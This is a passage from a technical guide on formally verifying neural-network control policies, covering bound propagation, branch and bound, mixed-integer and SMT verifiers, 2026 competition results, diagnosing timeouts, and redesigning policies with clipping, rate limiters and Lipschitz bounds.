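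The larger of the two limits is 0.5, so the action is at most 0.5 over the whole region, and the proof is complete. One neuron is still unstable, but the verifier doesn't need to split it into active and inactive cases.

Intervals would also complete the proof, but with more cuts. If the verifier keeps halving every piece that fails, it needs ten pieces. Eight of them are between 0.5 and 1, because the interval limit there is 0.5 plus the width of the piece. Tighter bounds on each piece reduce the number of pieces needed, which often determines whether the proof finishes for a large network.

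This alternation of cutting and bounding is called branch and bound. The version that Li and colleagues describe for control problems keeps a list of unsettled pieces. It computes a bound for each piece, removes those that satisfy the property, cuts the others in half and returns the halves to the list. It also searches the pieces for counterexamples, which can be easier to find in a small piece. If the list empties, the property holds. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

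The verifier can cut the input with the widest range, or the one with the largest product of width and slope in the linear limit. The second rule accounts for how strongly the action responds to each input. For a policy that reacts sharply to the newest reading and weakly to older ones, it cuts the newest reading's range first. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule, though it is not always better.

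A small verifier called SuperSimple shows how much depends on this last stage. It runs only the counterexample search, CROWN and α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so some of the gap may be due to speed.

### Many cases at once on a GPU

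A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. This suits bound propagation, because a backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication and follows the same steps for every piece. The verifier can therefore bound the unsettled pieces together in one batch, tens of thousands at a time according to Li and colleagues.

The simplex method is much harder to run this way because each case needs its own sequence of pivots, and each pivot depends on the result of the previous one.

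### Splitting neurons, and what β adds

A verifier can treat an unstable neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, as Reluplex does, instead of cutting an input's range. This causes a problem for bound propagation, because step 4 above picks the worst corner of the whole input box. The case "this neuron is on" usually covers only an oddly shaped part of that box, which may not include the corner.

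Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron of the two-neuron policy. In the "on" case, x is at least 0.5 and the neuron outputs x − 0.5. With the first neuron's old upper line, the limit is

a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5x.

Over the whole box, this reaches 1.5 at x = −1, an input where the second neuron is off. To bring in the missing condition, the verifier adds a multiple of x − 0.5, which is never negative in this case:

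a ≤ 1 − 0.5x + β(x − 0.5), for any β ≥ 0.

At β = 0.5, x cancels and the limit falls to 0.75. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced these multipliers and tunes them by gradient steps along with the slopes. In α,β-CROWN, α stands for the slopes of the lower lines and β for the multipliers that carry the split conditions into the bound. At the time, Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

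The "off" case also gives 0.75, so this split alone does not prove the bound of 0.6. The verifier would have to update the first neuron's range as well, which lowers the bound to 0.5 in both cases. Splitting the first neuron instead would have been better. If it is off, a is at most 0, and if it is on, a ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Verifiers use various rules to guess which neuron to split, and a poor guess can double the remaining work.

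### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

In principle, the computation needed to split inputs grows with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once gives 32 pieces for five inputs, 4,096 for twelve and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Splitting neurons takes more computation as the number of unstable neurons grows. Neuron splitting is therefore the better choice for an image classifier with thousands of pixels, while many controllers have few enough inputs to make splitting inputs practical.

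When a network has few inputs, a verifier can divide the input region into small cells and check each one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* for a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's network reads only position and velocity, and has five hidden layers of 30 neurons. They divided the input region into 341,523 cells and determined which of three actions the network could choose in each. ReluVal, a verifier that uses a refined form of interval bounds, took 73 seconds on one processor. Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, about 16 hours. Testing 100 random points per cell took 173 seconds and missed a possible action in one cell.

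Current tools make a similar distinction. Marabou's parallel mode splits input ranges by default only when the network has ten inputs or fewer (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

A driving policy with two sensors and five readings from each is close to that threshold, with ten inputs for an action bound and twelve for a change bound. But the count can mislead if the inputs to the change-bound query are the oldest reading from each sensor and the differences between successive readings. Only two of the twelve then have a wide range. The premise narrows the other ten, so the verifier may rarely need to cut their ranges.

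### The mixed-integer encoding

Another exact method leaves the search to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable neuron with limits l and u, the encoding adds one variable d, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u d, h ≤ z − l (1 − d).

If d = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which combines with h ≥ z to give h = z. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons don't need the variable d.

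For the first neuron of the two-neuron policy, the last two constraints are h₁ ≤ d₁ and h₁ ≤ x + 1 − d₁. An optimiser usually begins by letting d₁ take any value between 0 and 1. These constraints then limit h₁ to at most 0.5x + 0.5, the same upper line as in CROWN, and the limit on the action is again 0.75. The optimiser then branches on d₁. The action is at most 0 when d₁ = 0 and at most 0.5 when d₁ = 1.

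This method returns the true maximum, 0.5, along with an input that attains it, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a limit and test it. It also accepts any linear constraint between inputs, so the engineer can enter the premise of a change bound, with its extra numbers tᵢ, without changing it.

These optimisers are slow on larger networks because they make little use of GPUs. Loose limits l and u also weaken the constraints. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can first compute tight limits with α-CROWN, then pass the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Marabou has a similar mode, because neither Gurobi nor Marabou's own search is faster on every query.

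### Marabou's current method

Marabou still works like an SMT solver but keeps little of the original Reluplex procedure. At each stage of the search, it computes CROWN-type bounds using everything it has fixed so far. It then looks for a counterexample with a procedure called DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from satisfying h = max(0, z) and tries to reduce this total to zero. Working on the total avoids the back-and-forth of Reluplex, which repaired one pair at a time and, in the two-neuron policy, broke the other pair with each repair. If the total reaches zero, Marabou has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the neuron that seems to affect the total most.

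*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a solver for true/false logic, so that a contradiction found in one case can rule out others. Suppose the solver is searching for an action of at least 0.6 in the two-neuron policy. It assumes that the second neuron is off, then that the first is off too. The action is then at most 0, which is a contradiction. PICID analyzes the proof of this contradiction, which uses only the assumption about the first neuron, and records "the first neuron is on" as a rule for the rest of the search, including the cases where the second neuron is on. In a network with hundreds of neurons, one such rule can eliminate many cases. PICID currently handles only ReLU networks.

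Davis and Wu add rules before any case has failed. Their method temporarily fixes each unstable neuron as on and then as off, and records which other neurons this forces on or off. In the two-neuron policy, turning the first neuron off forces x to be at most 0, which turns the second off as well. That rule excludes "off, on", the one pattern of the four that no input produces. On 163 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each limited to 20 minutes, the extra rules cut timeouts from 40 to 15. They helped α,β-CROWN less, adding one to four proofs on each of the four image benchmarks.

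### Policies with tanh

Many policies end in tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If tanh appears only at the output, an action bound needs no special method. Because tanh is increasing, tanh(z) ≤ 0.9 exactly when z ≤ 1.47, so the engineer can remove the tanh and prove a limit on its input, z.

Bounding the change in the action is almost as easy. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the final action changes by no more than z does. This bound can be loose when the output is near its limit. If z moves from 3 to 5, the bound allows a change of 2, but the action changes by only about 0.005.

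When tanh appears in the hidden layers, the verifier has to bound it with lines too, usually a chord on one side and a tangent on the other. On the range from 0 to 1, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint are up to 0.094 apart. Splitting the range in half reduces the gap to at most 0.024, but further splits never remove it entirely. The verifier may still be able to prove a limit that leaves some slack above the true maximum, but one very close to the maximum may take an enormous number of splits.

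α,β-CROWN supports tanh and can split either the inputs or the range of an individual tanh. Marabou replaces the curve with linear approximations, looks for a counterexample, and refines the approximation if the one it finds is false. Its mixed-integer mode handles tanh only approximately, so it loses its main advantage, the exact answer.

### Recurrent policies

To verify a recurrent policy, the engineer can unroll it into an ordinary network by making one copy per time step and connecting each copy's memory output to the next copy's memory input. For a policy with two sensors and 64 neurons, one second of driving at 20 milliseconds per step gives 50 copies, with 3,200 neurons and 100 inputs in total. Any error in the limits on the memory carries over into the next copy. Bounding the change between consecutive actions doesn't require a second copy of the whole chain, because the chain already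 contains both actions.

The proof covers only the chosen number of steps from a stated initial memory. The engineer can instead treat the memory as an extra input with its own range and verify a single step. That proof holds at any time as long as the memory stays in that range, but the range will include memory states that no real history produces.

Many recurrent networks also multiply numbers together, for example to control how much of the old memory to keep. Linear bounds on a product can be very loose. If both factors lie between −1 and 1, the bounds that Li and colleagues give are −1 and 1 when both factors are zero, even though the product is then exactly zero.

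The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and another verifier, NNV, list recurrent networks as supported. But Ladner and colleagues' overview of the 2026 competition benchmarks includes no recurrent network, so the competition can't be used to estimate how long such proofs take.

### Choosing a method

| Network | Inputs | Input region | Answer needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | any | any | a fault, if one is easy to find | counterexample search |
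| ReLU or tanh | any | narrow, so that few neurons are unstable | a quick limit; "unknown" is acceptable | CROWN, then α-CROWN |
| ReLU or tanh | about ten or fewer | wide | proof or counterexample | branch and bound on inputs |
| large ReLU | dozens or more | narrow to moderate | proof or counterexample | branch and bound on neurons, with a GPU |
| small ReLU | any | moderate, or with many constraints between readings | the exact maximum | mixed-integer program |
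| small ReLU | any | moderate | proof or counterexample, without a GPU | Marabou |
| tanh in hidden layers | dozens or more | narrow | a limit with some slack | branch and bound on tanh ranges |
| recurrent | few per step | narrow, over a few steps | a limit with some slack | unrolling, then α-CROWN |

The boundaries between the rows are rough, and an engineer whose first verifier times out can try the same query on another. Zangooei and colleagues sent the same two-copy queries to mixed-integer, SMT and branch-and-bound verifiers.

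### Posing both bounds in α,β-CROWN

Li and colleagues' tutorial describes a Python interface in which the user writes the function to be bounded as a PyTorch module, PyTorch being a common library for neural networks. Adapted from their examples, the action bound for the two-neuron policy looks like this:

```
import torch
import torch.nn as nn
from abcrown import (ABCrownSolver, IOConstraints,
                     input_vars, output_vars)

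class TwoNeuronPolicy(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x) - torch.relu(x - 0.5)

x = input_vars(1)
y = output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(TwoNeuronPolicy(), x, y)

constraints = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x,
    output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 1.0),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 0.6),
)
print(solver.verify(constraints=constraints).status)
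```

The output constraint is the property to be proved. In VNN-LIB, the user asserts the violation instead, so anyone converting a query between the formats has to negate the output constraint. The interface accepts only < and > for outputs.

If the user has no specific limit in mind, `compute_bounds` returns guaranteed lower and upper limits on the action. By default, it refines them for up to 360 seconds. Setting `bab/max_iterations` to 1 skips the refinement and returns the plain CROWN limits.

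A change bound takes more preparation, because the verifier accepts only a box as its input region, with a separate range for each input. As described earlier, the inputs can then be the oldest reading and the differences, which the module adds up. Li and colleagues do something similar when they compare a system at two nearby states. For a policy with two readings, each difference being at most 0.02:

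```
class ActionChange(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, policy):
        super().__init__()
        self.policy = policy

    def forward(self, v):            # v holds r1, r2 - r1, r3 - r2
        r1 = v[:, 0:1]
        r2 = r1 + v[:, 1:2]
        r3 = r2 + v[:, 2:3]
        earlier = self.policy(torch.cat((r1, r2), dim=1))
        later = self.policy(torch.cat((r2, r3), dim=1))
        return later - earlier

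v = input_vars(3)
y = output_vars(1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(ActionChange(policy), v, y)

constraints = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=v,
    output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(v >= [-1.0, -0.02, -0.02])
                    & (v <= [1.0, 0.02, 0.02]),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 0.82),
)
print(solver.verify(constraints=constraints).status)
```

This rules out upward jumps of 0.82 or more. A second run with `y[0] > -0.82` covers downward jumps. The box lets r₃ go as high as 1.04, slightly beyond the track's edge, so the proof covers a little more than necessary.

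The linear steering policy from earlier, −0.5 r₂ − 20 (r₂ − r₁), shows why a change bound needs linear limits. Its largest change under this premise is 0.81. Intervals bound each copy separately, between about −41 and 41, so they can only show that the change is at most about 83. CROWN's backward pass expresses both copies in terms of the same three inputs, so r₁ cancels and the bound is 0.81 without any cuts. In a ReLU network, the cancellation is only partial, because each unstable neuron adds its own error in each copy.

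If the premise limits the total movement instead, the module must also return |r₂ − r₁| + |r₃ − r₂|. The property then requires that either the total exceeds 0.02 or the action changes by less than Δ. Li and colleagues use this either-or form for any property that has to hold only under a condition. The verifier can discard a piece of the box as soon as its bounds prove either condition.

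## Where verifiers run out of time on control policies

The verifiers of 2026 answer many collision-avoidance queries on small controllers in a few seconds, where Reluplex often needed hours. But the same tools time out on networks of a few hundred neurons, and sometimes fewer than a hundred, when the policy reads a sensor history, the query bounds how much the action can change, and the result must cover the whole operating range. A sensor history adds inputs, and a bound on change requires two copies of the policy in the query.

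### Ten minutes per query for three network policies

The most direct measurements come from Zangooei and colleagues, who ran three verifiers on two-copy queries about three trained policies, with a 600-second limit per run.

| Policy | Task | Inputs | Neurons per layer | Neurons per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, wide | chooses a video bit rate | 25 | 768, then 128 | 896 |
| Pensieve, narrow | chooses a video bit rate | 25 | 384, then 64 | 448 |
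| CMARS | allocates radio capacity | 19 | two or three layers of 32 | 64 or 96 |
| Aurora | adjusts a sending rate | 9 | three layers of 128 | 384 |

Pensieve's first layer consists of six separate blocks, one for each kind of input, so each neuron reads at most eight numbers. Marabou does not support this structure, which left two verifiers for Pensieve, α,β-CROWN and the optimiser Gurobi applied to the mixed-integer encoding. With α,β-CROWN, splitting input ranges worked better than splitting neurons, even for networks with more than ten inputs. The paper lists a server processor and no GPU, so α,β-CROWN may have run much more slowly than usual.

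The wide Pensieve is twice as wide as the narrow one and has 103,174 parameters to its 27,142, yet both reached nearly the same reward in training. On the property that higher throughput must not lower the bit rate by three or more levels, the narrow version had about 45% fewer undecided queries.

Zangooei and colleagues also varied how much of each input's range the verifiers had to cover, so 60% coverage means the middle 60% of the range. The verifiers settled most queries at 60% and 80% coverage but left a substantially larger share undecided at 100%, especially for robustness.

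These percentages apply to each input's range, so they cover a much smaller share of the full region's volume. If the six inputs that list the available bit rates stay fixed and 19 inputs vary, 80% of each range makes up 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, of that volume. The part left out includes the extreme conditions that an engineer would particularly want to cover, such as a nearly empty video buffer.

In CMARS, even a network with fewer than 4,000 parameters caused timeouts. Gurobi settled every query for the network with two layers of 32 neurons, but timed out on some when a third layer was added. No verifier was best throughout. For the three-layer version with 15 possible allocations, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. For the version with 30 allocations, Gurobi proved more queries than Marabou, and α,β-CROWN finished every query.

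Some violations were large. In one two-layer CMARS network, under light traffic with few active devices, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. In another, a small change under moderate load moved it from 9 units to 1. A mobile operator who tested only typical traffic could easily miss both.

For Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three properties at 70% coverage. At 100%, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out on every property and returned "unknown", while Gurobi found a violation of each. Given the proofs at 70%, every violation must have at least one of the nine inputs in the outer 15% at one end of its range. This region is most of the input space, because 70% coverage of nine inputs is only about 4% of the volume. Since none of the properties holds over the full range, these results can't be used to estimate how long a full-range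 proof would take for a network of this size.

### Control problems in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, and each benchmark carried equal weight. α,β-CROWN won with a score of 2,344 and settled 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

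Several benchmarks concern control. The table compares their results with the previous year's, which come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The last two columns count the tools that settled every query, excluding SobolBox, which estimates output limits from samples and so cannot prove a property. The time limits are averages for 2026, except the one for ACAS Xu.

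| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries in 2026 | Time limit | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 3 | 3 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | about 90 s | 1 | 3 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | about 600 s | 4 | 4 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | about 900 s | 5 | 8 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | about 27 s | 1 | 2 |
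| Adaptive cruise control | not stated | not stated | 50 | about 100 s | – | 1 |

The ACAS Xu queries use the ten original properties, including property 7, which covers the full range of all five inputs and on which Reluplex timed out. Three tools now solve it in under two minutes. The cersyve queries also cover a whole state space. Each of their networks combines a policy, the physics of a control task and a safety certificate, a function that marks states from which the system stays safe. The LinearizeNN queries involve a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and the network includes an image generator.

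α,β-CROWN settled every query in the table in both years, so the main change since 2025 is that more tools can do the same. PyRAT, for example, went from 40 to 163 of the 194 queries in NN4Sys, a benchmark for computer systems that includes five networks for choosing video bit rates. α,β-CROWN settled all 194 both times.

A benchmark that the best tool has solved completely cannot show that tool's limit. The control networks with stated sizes also have at most six inputs, far fewer than most policies that take a history as input. The closest thing to a change bound may be two new sets of ACAS Xu queries, "monotonic" and "isomorphic", which exist only in the new query format. Their names suggest that they compare two runs or two networks, but the 2026 report does not describe them. All 50 monotonic queries had violations. Of the 50 isomorphic queries, α,β-CROWN proved 46 and found violations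 in the other four, while Vibecheck, second overall, settled 38.

Competition results may also overstate how well the tools perform. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers adapt their tools to the benchmarks, whereas most users run a verifier with its default settings.

### Why the parameter count misleads

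The smallest network in the table, with 275 parameters, was among the hardest to verify. It comes from LSNC-ReLU, which concerns a simulated drone and a function that should decrease as the drone settles into a stable state. Apart from α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, no tool settled more than nine of its 80 queries, and those nine were all violations. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the difficulty, but the short time limit probably contributed. Another likely reason is that the property compares the function's value at two moments, so errors in two bounds add up, as they do in a change bound.

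At the other extreme, four verifiers settled every query about the TLL networks, the largest of which has 67 million parameters, many of them zero. That network encodes a function of two inputs built from 64 linear formulas, and a verifier can cover a two-dimensional input region with a manageable number of pieces.

Image classifiers are larger still, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters. Each query covers small changes to one photograph, affecting between one and all 150,528 of its pixel values. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, checks whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. In such a tiny region, most neurons never switch between on and off, so the network is almost linear, however many parameters it has.

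Proving an action bound for a small region around one recorded input covers almost none of the situations in which the controller will act. Over the whole operating range, most neurons switch between active and inactive somewhere, because a neuron that never switched would contribute only a constant or a linear term.

### Wide layers and long histories

The driving network of Verma and colleagues has three layers of 600 neurons. Of the policies whose layers the 2026 competition report or Zangooei and colleagues describe, the widest with ordinary, fully connected layers is Aurora, which has 128 neurons per layer, and its proofs cover only 70% of each input's range. Pensieve's first layer is wider, at 768 neurons, but it is split into separate blocks, which makes it much simpler than a fully connected layer of that width. The TLL networks are large, but their developers generated them at random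 and did not train them to control anything. These measurements therefore don't show whether any current verifier could prove a full-range action bound or change bound for the driving network.

Long input histories raise the same doubt. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a policy that parks a simulated Audi. The policy takes five successive laser scans of 61 distances each, or 305 numbers, plus some vehicle signals. Its outputs control throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear.

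The researchers took three moments from successful parking manoeuvres and defined two dangerous combinations of outputs for each, such as nearly full throttle with a sharp left turn. Marabou reported that none of the six combinations occurred. They then added random noise to the laser distances and repeated each test 1,000 times. At some noise levels, the policy produced a dangerous combination, in one case in 11% of runs. With very strong noise, the car often stayed where it was.

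These results do not show how well Marabou handles 305 laser inputs, because every query fixed the inputs at recorded or randomly drawn values. Running the network once on the same values would have given the same answer. Bellotti and colleagues leave queries over ranges of inputs to future work.

### What makes a query slow

Unstable neurons are the most direct cause, because each one adds an error to the bounds and a possible split to the search. A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter isolates this effect. It rewrites a network so that the network computes the same function with more unstable neurons. To see how this is possible, take a neuron that is always on, with an output z between 1 and 3, and replace it with

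2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

The value is still z, but the formula contains two unstable neurons. CROWN's upper line for the original neuron is exact, but its upper line for the replacement is at least 0.5 too high somewhere in the range. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 ReluSplitter queries, some of which were unmodified originals, while PyRAT settled 94.

Wider networks usually have more unstable neurons, but not always. Kaulen compared three pairs of image classifiers, each with a standard and a wider version, on 10,000 queries per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds. In the first pair, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of queries for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. The timeout rates were 2.4% and 4.0% in the second pair, and 1.3% for both networks in the third.

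A larger input region makes more neurons unstable and gives the verifier more space to cover. The Pensieve and Aurora results show the combined effect. Verification time can grow steeply enough to make a timeout predictable. In the Reluplex experiment described earlier, doubling the region from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplied the time by 11. If the next doubling did the same, the proof would take about 44 hours.

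A longer history adds inputs, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Zangooei and colleagues gave Aurora three past measurements of each of its three signals, which kept it to nine inputs. They cite Aurora's developers, who found that two steps of history work about as well as ten steps, which would take 30 inputs. But a long history does little harm if the policy almost ignores the older readings.

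Errors build up from layer to layer, which could explain the CMARS timeouts that appeared with a third layer. But the third layer also added 32 neurons, and the three-layer networks differed greatly from one another, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

The second copy in a change bound doubles the number of neurons, and it also makes the remaining errors more damaging. The two-neuron policy a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows why. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the later input x′ differ from x by at most 0.01. The action can then change by at most 0.01. Without any cuts, and with the best slopes, the linear bounds are:

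later action ≤ 0.5x′ + 0.505

earlier action ≥ 0.5x − 0.25

change ≤ 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.755 = 0.76

For a single action, the same method gave a limit of 0.75 when the true maximum was 0.5, but for the change in action, the limit is 76 times the true value. This is because the verifier's bounds allow the later copy to be at its upper bound while the earlier copy is at its lower bound, which nearly equal inputs cannot produce. On a piece where no neuron switches, such as x from 0.1 to 0.4, the two copies cancel and the limit falls to the correct 0.01. The verifier must therefore keep cutting the input range until the pieces around the switching points are small.

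Verifiers also run out of time when the claimed limit is close to the true one. With interval bounds and repeated halving, proving a limit of 0.6 for the two-neuron policy took 10 pieces. A limit of 0.51 takes 66, and 0.501 takes 514. A limit of 0.5 also holds, but this method would never finish proving it. More inputs make the problem worse, because making the pieces ten times narrower in each of n inputs creates 10ⁿ times as many. Linear bounds need only one cut in this example, but in larger networks they too usually leave an error that shrinks only as the pieces shrink.

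Two networks with the same layers and the same input region can differ in how hard they are to verify because of what they learned. Zangooei and colleagues saved Pensieve every 10,000 training steps and verified each version. Early versions violated the throughput property more often than later ones, which mostly satisfied it. The share of undecided queries also varied considerably between versions, which the researchers attribute to the shape of the learned function. Some queries that were safe at one stage became unsafe after more training, so a proof for one version does not carry over to the next.

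### Diagnosing a timeout

A timeout does not show which of these causes is responsible. The following tests help identify the cause, and the first two take little computing time.

1. **Search for a violation.** Run the counterexample search for longer, from more starting points, and include the edges of the input region. If it finds a violation, the property is false over the stated region, and the engineer has to decide whether the input could really occur. If it finds none, record the largest action or change that it reached, because the true maximum is at least that high. The Aurora results are a warning against stopping here, since α,β-CROWN's search missed violations that Gurobi found.

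2. **Count the unstable neurons in each layer.** The verifier computes the necessary limits anyway. When the input region is a box, the limits for the first layer are exact, so an unstable neuron there really does switch somewhere in the region. If most of the first layer is unstable, the region is probably too large for the network. If instability appears mainly in later layers, the limits may be too loose. To check, run the network on many random inputs and note which neurons are sometimes on and sometimes off. Neurons that the verifier calls unstable but that never switch in these runs point to loose limits, although rare switches can escape the sample. If only a few dozen neurons are unstable, an exact method such as mixed-integer solving has a good chance.

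3. **Halve the region.** If both halves finish quickly, region size was the problem, and dividing the work further should complete the proof. If one half finishes and the other does not, keep halving the difficult one. It often leads to a place where the action comes close to the limit, or to a violation. If neither half gets noticeably easier, try fixing some inputs at single values. When fixing the oldest readings makes the query finish, the length of the history is to blame.

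4. **Loosen the limit.** Suppose that a limit of 0.6 times out and 0.8 succeeds. If the search in step 1 reached 0.59, the original limit was very close to the true maximum. If the search reached only 0.3, either the search is poor or the verifier's bounds are loose. A limit that still fails when it is several times larger than anything the search found points strongly to loose bounds.

5. **For a change bound, test the second copy separately.** Give both copies the same history and compute the first bound on the change, without any cuts. The true change is zero, so the whole result is error. In the two-neuron policy it is 0.75. If the error is larger than the Δ to be proved, the verifier has no chance without many cuts. It also helps to prove an action bound on one copy over the same region. If that finishes easily, the difficulty comes from comparing the copies.

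6. **Change the engine.** This is worth trying even when the earlier tests point elsewhere. For the wide Pensieve, only one of the two verifiers settled about 60% of the queries that had an answer at all, while the other timed out. For the narrow version, the figure was about 35%. König and colleagues found the same pattern on 79 image classifiers, where no verifier was best on all queries. If a second engine finishes, the first one's method was a poor match for the query. If every engine times out even on a small region with a generous limit, more computing time is unlikely to help, and the policy itself probably has to change.

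## What to change when the proof does not finish

When no verifier can prove or disprove a property, engineers can change the policy instead. Some changes make the property true by construction, while others only make it more likely to hold or easier to prove. Most of them make the controller somewhat slower or less capable.

| Change | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| clip the output, or end the network in tanh | an action bound | training can suffer |
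| add a rate limiter | a change bound | slower reactions |
| limit the network's Lipschitz constant | a change bound that grows with the movement of the readings | lower reward if the constant is small |
| penalise abrupt actions during training | nothing | sometimes reward; the proof is still to do |
| include the verifier's bounds in training | nothing until a final proof succeeds | slower training, tested mainly on small networks |
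| replace the network | whatever the engineer can prove about the replacement | often performance |

### Limiting the output

Clipping replaces any command beyond a limit with the limit itself, so the action bound holds for every input and for a network of any size, and you can check it by reading one line of code. If the range is −1 to 1, ending the network in tanh gives the same guarantee. Neither clipping nor tanh increases the difference between two outputs, so a bound on how much the raw output can change also holds for the limited output.

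A clipped command can still be a bad one. An absurdly large steering command, for example, becomes full lock, which may be just as dangerous. Clipping can also disturb training, a problem that *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) calls action windup. The simulator responds only to the clipped action, so its response does not discourage the raw output from drifting far outside the range. Using the clipped action instead of the raw one in the learning update introduces a bias. Some policies avoid clipping by drawing their actions from a beta distribution, which only produces values between fixed limits. But such a policy has to become almost deterministic before it chooses values near a limit with high probability.

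A rate limiter stores the previous command and lets the new one differ from it by at most a fixed amount. With a limit of 0.1 per step, the command at step t is

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + clip(π(xₜ) − aₜ₋₁, −0.1, 0.1).

This limits the change to 0.1 without assuming anything about the readings. If the software also clips π(xₜ) to the permitted range, the new command lies between two permitted values, so the action bound holds too.

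This change makes the car slower to react. With steering commands from −1 to 1, going from full left to full right takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds at 50 steps a second. At 200 km/h, the car travels 22 metres in that time.

An engineer can loosen this limit by applying it only when the readings have moved by less than δ in total. This enforces exactly the conditional change bound described earlier and still lets the policy react at full speed to a sudden event. However, a sensor glitch that moves the readings by δ or more also switches the limiter off.

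The limiter has to store the command that the machine actually carried out. If two replies in a row reach TORCS too late to take effect and the limiter updates its stored value anyway, the third command can differ by 0.3 from the one TORCS is still applying.

A network trained without a limiter may also perform badly behind one. The same readings now lead to different commands depending on the previous command, which the network may not receive as an input. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, add the previous command to the inputs and build the limit into the last layer. For each joint of a robot, the new command is

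a = a_prev + R · u / √(1 + u²),

where u is the network's raw output. R is either the joint's limit per step or the distance from the previous command to the end of the range in the direction of u, whichever is smaller. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the command cannot break either limit. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and the previous command was 0.95, R is 0.05 for an upward move and the new command stays below 1.

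Liao and colleagues compared this built-in limit with correcting forbidden commands after the network has produced them. In the second method, the critic, the part of the learning algorithm that estimates how good an action is, did not account for the correction. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, three joints could move by 0.2 per step and three by 0.5. The average return was 4,290 with the built-in limit and 1,798 with the later correction. On a simulated humanoid, the difference was much smaller, at 5,620 against 5,191. They also report that policies with the built-in limit match the returns of policies with no rate limit. Training the network with the limiter from the start can therefore greatly reduce the loss in return.

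### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A rate limiter restricts the action equally in all situations. A bound on the Lipschitz constant instead ties the change in the action to the change in the readings. If a policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, then

|π(x′) − π(x)| ≤ γ · ‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For a sensor history, the entries of x′ − x are the differences between consecutive readings. If their absolute values add up to at most δ, then ‖x′ − x‖ is at most δ too, and the change bound holds with Δ = γδ. For instance, a policy with γ = 5 changes its action by at most 0.1 when the readings move by 0.02 in total. It can still respond strongly when the readings move a lot.

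This route loses some precision even when γ is exact. The linear steering policy from earlier, −0.5 r₂ − 20 (r₂ − r₁), has a Lipschitz constant of √(20² + 20.5²) = 28.6. For δ = 0.02, the limit comes out as 0.57, but the true limit is 0.41. The constant also depends on units, because the formula adds changes in speed and track position as if they were the same kind of quantity. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots typically uses one limit for all input directions. An engineer who wants a stricter limit for one sensor has to rescale the inputs first.

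Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so practical methods compute an upper bound. The simplest method multiplies the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most that its weights can stretch any change in its input. ReLU and tanh never stretch a change, so the product can leave them out.

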